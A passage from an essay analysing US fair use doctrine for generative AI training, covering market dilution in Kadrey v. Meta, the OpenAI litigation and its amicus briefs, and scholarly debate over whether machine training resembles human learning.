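He expected the damage to vary. Readers who want Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson will still buy it, but a lesser-known biography of Johnson could lose many of its sales. AI books probably won't hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but they could keep the next Agatha Christie from earning enough to keep writing. He thought news and gardening guides were more exposed than literary novels.

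The authors had hardly argued dilution. They left it out of their complaint and their own request for judgment, and later pointed to articles about AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with these authors' books, how many sales they took, and how much worse Llama would be without copyrighted training data. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales after the release of Llama 3, and the authors offered no data in reply. Chhabria held that, although Meta had the burden of proof, speculation was not enough to send the question to a jury.

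The expert's finding is weak evidence that dilution won't happen, since it covers only a short period after the release of one model, but it was enough for Meta to prevail on this point because the authors offered no evidence of their own. Chhabria stressed that his ruling bound only these thirteen authors and did not make Meta's training lawful in general. A year later the authors asked him to let them appeal immediately. Meta argued against this in its *Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Certify Partial Summary Judgment Order* (2026).

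### Lawful competition

Authors Alliance, which represents authors who favor broad fair use, calls dilution "ordinary competition" in its brief in the OpenAI litigation. As Kang (2026) explains in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, the group argues that the fourth fair use factor covers uses that substitute for an author's protected expression, not new works that compete for the same readers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives the example of Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels and cannot use copyright to stop other people from selling romances. The foundation sees no reason why AI assistance should change that. Authors Alliance also fears that a rule made for AI would spread beyond AI, because "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it."

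Chhabria answers that an ordinary rival hasn't copied the author's book to enter the market. The dispute is over whether it is enough that copying made the competing product possible, or whether that product must itself contain protected expression. The word "effect" in section 107 favors Chhabria, but the precedents in New York lean the other way. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit wrote that copyright does not protect against the loss of a sale because a snippet gave the reader a fact. In *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, Cleary Gottlieb expects that opinion, and a more recent one that also emphasizes classic substitution, to guide the judge in New York.

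### The OpenAI litigation

That judge is Sidney Stein, who is hearing *In re OpenAI*, a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs include *The New York Times*, other news publishers and a proposed class of book authors. Publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial. The requests were still pending in November. Sag expects the ruling to be the first on this question in the Second Circuit and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

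The Justice Department filed its statement on September 1. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reported that this was apparently the first time the federal government had taken a position in any of these cases, and that the statement is only advisory. The department argues that training and output are separate uses. It says training cannot replace anything because it shows nothing to the public, and output counts as market harm only if it is substantially similar to a protected work. In the department's view, Chhabria wrongly merged the two uses, and the Copyright Office's support for dilution deserves no deference.

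Treating training and output as separate uses fits *Warhol*, but the department goes too far when it calls future output irrelevant to training. Developers train models to produce output, and the department itself relies on what models can do when it calls training transformative. If a court counts the benefits of the output under the first factor, it has little reason to ignore the output's market harm under the fourth.

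The department also warns that licensing fees would favor the largest technology companies, which can afford them, and old media companies, which own the most text. It takes no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible.

On November 6, Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs: 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither. At least 44 of them discuss dilution, according to a count that Kang cites. Entertainment industry unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that better models would make genre fiction authors more worried about losing sales on Amazon. The prediction shows that someone at the company foresaw the competition, but the plaintiffs still need the sales data that was missing in *Kadrey*.

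News publishers face a further problem, because nobody owns facts. If a reader asks ChatGPT who won an election instead of opening the *Times*, the paper loses a visit, but the answer may not take anything that copyright protects. Publishers have a better claim when a chatbot fetches an article and repeats or closely summarizes it, which the Copyright Office considers a possible market substitute. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, makes a similar distinction in a brief it asked to file in support of neither side. Rijo reports that the foundation considers the training behind ChatGPT likely fair use, but the reproduction of fetched pages likely not.

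## Whether a machine's training is like a person's learning

People learn to write by reading, and a novelist doesn't owe royalties to every author who influenced them. Defenders of AI training often argue that developers should have the same freedom. If they are right, competition from AI output is no more a legal harm than competition from a new writer who learned from other people's books.

### The fair learning proposal

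Lemley and Casey's *Fair Learning* starts from the rule that copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas, facts or methods in the work. Someone who reads a history book may retell the facts in it. People can usually learn the unprotected parts without copying anything, because reading a printed book makes no copy, but a computer has to copy the whole work, including the protected expression.

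Lemley and Casey's main example is a self-driving car. Its developer copies your street photograph to teach the car what a stop sign looks like, and has no interest in how you lit or framed the picture. If you could forbid that copying, your copyright would in practice let you control a fact about stop signs. Lemley and Casey therefore propose a presumption that the first fair use factor favors a developer who copies works to learn and use their unprotected parts, even if the works are fiction and are copied whole. They argue that market harm should outweigh this presumption only if the use directly interferes with a work's core market, and that a missed training fee wouldn't be enough.

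They add two practical arguments to their point that nobody could license so many works. The first is that gaps in the data make systems worse. Facial recognition, for example, makes more mistakes with people from small racial groups, partly because developers have fewer of their faces to train on. The second is that copyright owners can seek up to $150,000 per work without proving any loss, which could ruin a developer that copied millions. The argument about gaps is persuasive for facial recognition, but it does little to explain why a music generator needs this year's pop songs.

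### Systems that make creative works

*Fair Learning* explains in a footnote that its main claim includes the word "generally" because fair use should depend partly on what a system produces. The article's hard case is MuseNet, an OpenAI program from 2019 that could play Mozart in the style of Katy Perry. Systems like this copy works for their expression, and their output may compete with the originals.

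In 2021 this was an exception in an article largely about cars, speech recognition and face scanners. It now covers many of the products in the lawsuits. Image and music generators clearly fall within it, but chatbots are harder to place. Lemley and Casey thought that a language system is trained on prose to learn how words follow one another in ordinary conversation, which fits a chatbot that drafts emails. But a company that wants its model to write good thrillers also wants it to learn how they are written.

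The exception is narrower than it looks. Lemley and Casey say that even a system like MuseNet might be learning fairly, since people may learn music by singing other people's songs, and a court could judge the output separately. They doubt that fair use would protect a program that writes new songs in Taylor Swift's style if those songs are similar enough to infringe. The maker of a generator whose songs resemble no particular song would have a harder case than the maker of a self-driving car, but could still win under their proposal.

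### Turkewitz on new technology

Turkewitz has criticized Lemley's work on a related subject. *Unfair Disruption*, which Lemley wrote with Mark McKenna, is about how established businesses use the law to keep out new technology. Turkewitz replied in *Copyright and A Defense Of ‘Unfair’ Competition*, an undated piece that Hypebot republished from Medium some time after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. He agreed that incumbents do this but denied that copyright works this way, since it affects a new company only if that company wants to use other people's creative works. He also discussed Grokster, a file-sharing company that Lemley had represented. In his reading, the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster because it promoted infringement, not because of its technology.

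He also mentioned AI in passing, writing that a truly disruptive entrant would find a way to produce works without human creators. He gave AI as a possible example and said nobody was trying to ban that. He didn't address what the AI had learned from, but the remark fits his later emphasis on consent, because in both cases he objects to what companies do with other people's work, not to the machine itself.

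The same essay fits less well with the market dilution theory, which treats competing output as market harm even when it copies no particular work. Turkewitz wrote that copyright "is not about competition" and protects authors only from competition with unauthorized versions or derivatives of their own work. He also quoted the law professor Jane Ginsburg's argument that making authors prove harm devalues authorship. Anyone with this view doesn't need the dilution theory, because they see the unlicensed copying itself as the wrong. But section 107 requires courts to consider the effect on the market.

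### Copies and who pays for them

In *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, Brauneis (2024) tests the comparison by examining how copyright law treats human learning. Copyright doesn't restrict reading, watching or listening, but it has no general exemption for copies made in order to learn. An aspiring novelist who photocopies an entire library book to study at home infringes, even if nothing they write ever resembles it. In a dispute over course readings at Georgia State University, a court examined 48 book excerpts individually and found that 11 were not fair use. The university never argued that it could copy a whole book.

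People also pay, directly or indirectly, for most of what they learn from. Daniel Jeffries, who thinks training is fair use, wrote that *New York Times* journalists didn't pay Hemingway's estate for learning to write short, sharp sentences. Brauneis replies that some of them surely bought the novels. He estimates that American households own about 14.3 billion books, nearly all of them lawful copies. Libraries also buy their books, and advertisers pay for much of what people read or watch for free.

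This argument is strong against a company that takes its books from a pirate site, but much weaker against one that buys them, as Anthropic did with millions of printed books. A reader pays for a copy but pays nothing extra to learn from it, and an author can't choose who buys the book. If the developer were treated like a reader, the author would therefore earn the profit on one sale and have no right to refuse.

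Brauneis's account of damages supports the same conclusion. He imagines a writer who learns from an illegal copy of *For Whom the Bell Tolls* and then writes a novel that doesn't copy it. The new novel makes a million dollars, and schools assign it instead of Hemingway's. Hemingway's estate could recover no more in actual damages and profits than its profit on one copy of his book.

People put work on free web pages hoping that someone will like it, remember their name, and perhaps buy a concert ticket or look at an advertisement. A training run does none of this, so Brauneis doubts that it counts as reading. He acknowledges that a 2014 case about a television recording service that let viewers skip commercials may support the opposite view.

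Atkinson (2026), in *Unfair Learning*, turns the comparison against the companies. His summary of the article, *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can’t You?*, takes their arguments and applies them to a person who downloads whatever they like. That person also learns ideas from books and makes new things with them, is less likely to quote a paragraph by accident, and can't write hundreds of novels a minute. If these arguments excuse the company, they excuse the person even more, and nobody would have to pay for a book again. (Atkinson also says that general-purpose models have yet to produce new mathematical proofs. That is out of date, but his main argument doesn't depend on it.)

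Lemley and Casey accept part of this. They would let scientists photocopy journal articles to get the data, and they don't think the law should treat robots and humans differently. But their principle wouldn't cover someone who downloads a novel to enjoy it, because that person wants the expression. Applied evenly, it also gives a weaker defense to a company that copies novels to learn how novelists write.

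### What a model takes from a work

Lee (2025) told the Senate that a model identifies "statistical relationships among words" during training. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that an image model learns from many pictures of cups what makes something a cup. If training did nothing more, it would resemble the stop sign case.

Brauneis checked this against LAION-5B, the dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its pictures with "cup" in the caption include an impressionist oil painting by Diane Leonard and a surrealist sketch by Jacek Yerka of a castle in a teacup. The captions also name schools of art, describe colors and textures, and identify thousands of artists, many of them still working. A developer who only wanted to teach a model about cups could leave all this out. Developers keep it because customers ask for pictures in particular styles. OpenAI designed its image generator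 DALL-E 3 to decline requests for the style of a living artist, which would be unnecessary if the model couldn't imitate such styles.

This is good evidence that models learn more than facts, but it doesn't show that they infringe, because people learn style too. A journalist who picks up Hemingway's short sentences has taken one of his creative choices, and copyright allows it. Brauneis agrees that neither people nor well-trained models usually copy enough of these choices from one work to infringe it. He concludes that developers deserve no better treatment than human authors, who have no blanket exemption.

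People and models differ more in what they memorize. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) quotes the scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who say that all generative models memorize some of their training data. Charlesworth goes further, arguing that training encodes the works into the model token by token. In an experiment that Brauneis cites, researchers made 175 million targeted attempts to extract training images from image generators and got 94 near-identical copies, which suggests that such copies are rare. This result fits a model that retains a few works closely and mostly patterns from the rest, although a model can also contain works that nobody has managed to extract.

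### Scale and the schoolchildren

Brauneis puts GPT-4's training text at about 10 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to finish it.

He thinks this matters because copyright law allows reading on the assumption that readers have human limits. People forget most of what they read. If everyone could recall a page perfectly after one look, showing someone a book would amount to giving them a copy, and Congress would probably have written different rules. A training run analyzes every text in the same way, which people could match only by keeping copies. That is a good reason to doubt that training is "just reading", but scale alone can't decide the question, because Google also processed books on a scale no person could match and its search tool was still fair use.

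Judge Alsup relied on the comparison twice in *Bartz*. When discussing the purpose of the copying, he likened Anthropic's models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer", a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic’s Training of LLMs with Authors’ Works ‘Quintessentially Transformative’* (2025). When discussing market harm, he likened the authors' complaint to a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works."

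Two days later, in *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria called the second comparison "inapt", saying that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" creating a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. According to White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI*, he also accused Alsup of "blowing off the most important factor in the fair use analysis." Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* calls the comparison absurd, citing the speed and scale of generative AI and its ability to memorize works.

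The judges disagree about harm. Alsup argues that an author has no claim against pupils who grow up to write rival books, however many there are. Chhabria thinks the number of rival books and the ease of making them hurt the author. The comparison between training and learning can't settle this disagreement, because a court has to decide whether market dilution counts as harm before it can say whether the comparison holds. The comparison also leaves out that schools generally buy or license their textbooks, although Alsup did refuse to excuse Anthropic's pirated library.

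Manatt's *Making Sense of the First Two—Often Contradictory, Sometimes Confounding—Gen AI* notes another tension in *Bartz*. Alsup stressed how transformative the technology is, yet he excused the training because the machine learns much as a person does.

### Non-expressive use

Matthew Sag's theory of non-expressive use is a stronger defense because it doesn't require a machine to resemble a person. The test is whether the copying communicates an author's original expression to a new audience. A plagiarism checker copies student essays in full, but nobody reads the copies in place of the originals. Sag applies the same reasoning to a model whose output isn't substantially similar to the works in its training data. Japan's copyright statute similarly permits uses that aren't meant to let anyone enjoy the work, unless they unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

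Sag (2024), in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, offers a framework for judging particular systems and doesn't try to prove that generative AI is lawful. He considers, among other issues, whether the developer had lawful access and respected paywalls and opt-outs, and whether the output systematically substitutes for human expression. Considering opt-outs gives an owner's refusal some weight, though much less than Turkewitz would give it.

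Atkinson objects that a theory based on a machine's inability to enjoy books rewards AI for being less like a human, even though laws exist for humans. Brauneis illustrates a similar objection with an employer who drugs workers so that they feel no pleasure, then has them read copied books and answer customers' requests. If copying were fair whenever nobody enjoyed the work, the employer could copy every book in print. But the employer's copying would not qualify under Sag's own definition, which also excludes copying meant to help people comprehend the expression, because the drugged workers would still understand what they read.

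A better objection, from Brauneis, is that copyright protects what people learn from a work as well as the pleasure they take in it. In 1790, Congress titled the first US copyright statute an act "for the encouragement of learning." If authors write partly to teach, training a model to write uses their books for one of the purposes they already serve.

The ROSS case is also a problem for Sag's theory. If the test were communication to a new audience, the fact that ROSS's users never saw the headnotes should have helped the company a great deal. Judge Bibas still ruled against ROSS in the district court, and the Third Circuit upheld his ruling in September 2026, because the headnotes had gone into a competing research tool. Lemley and Casey's proposal fits that outcome better, since it makes an exception for uses that directly interfere with a work's core market.
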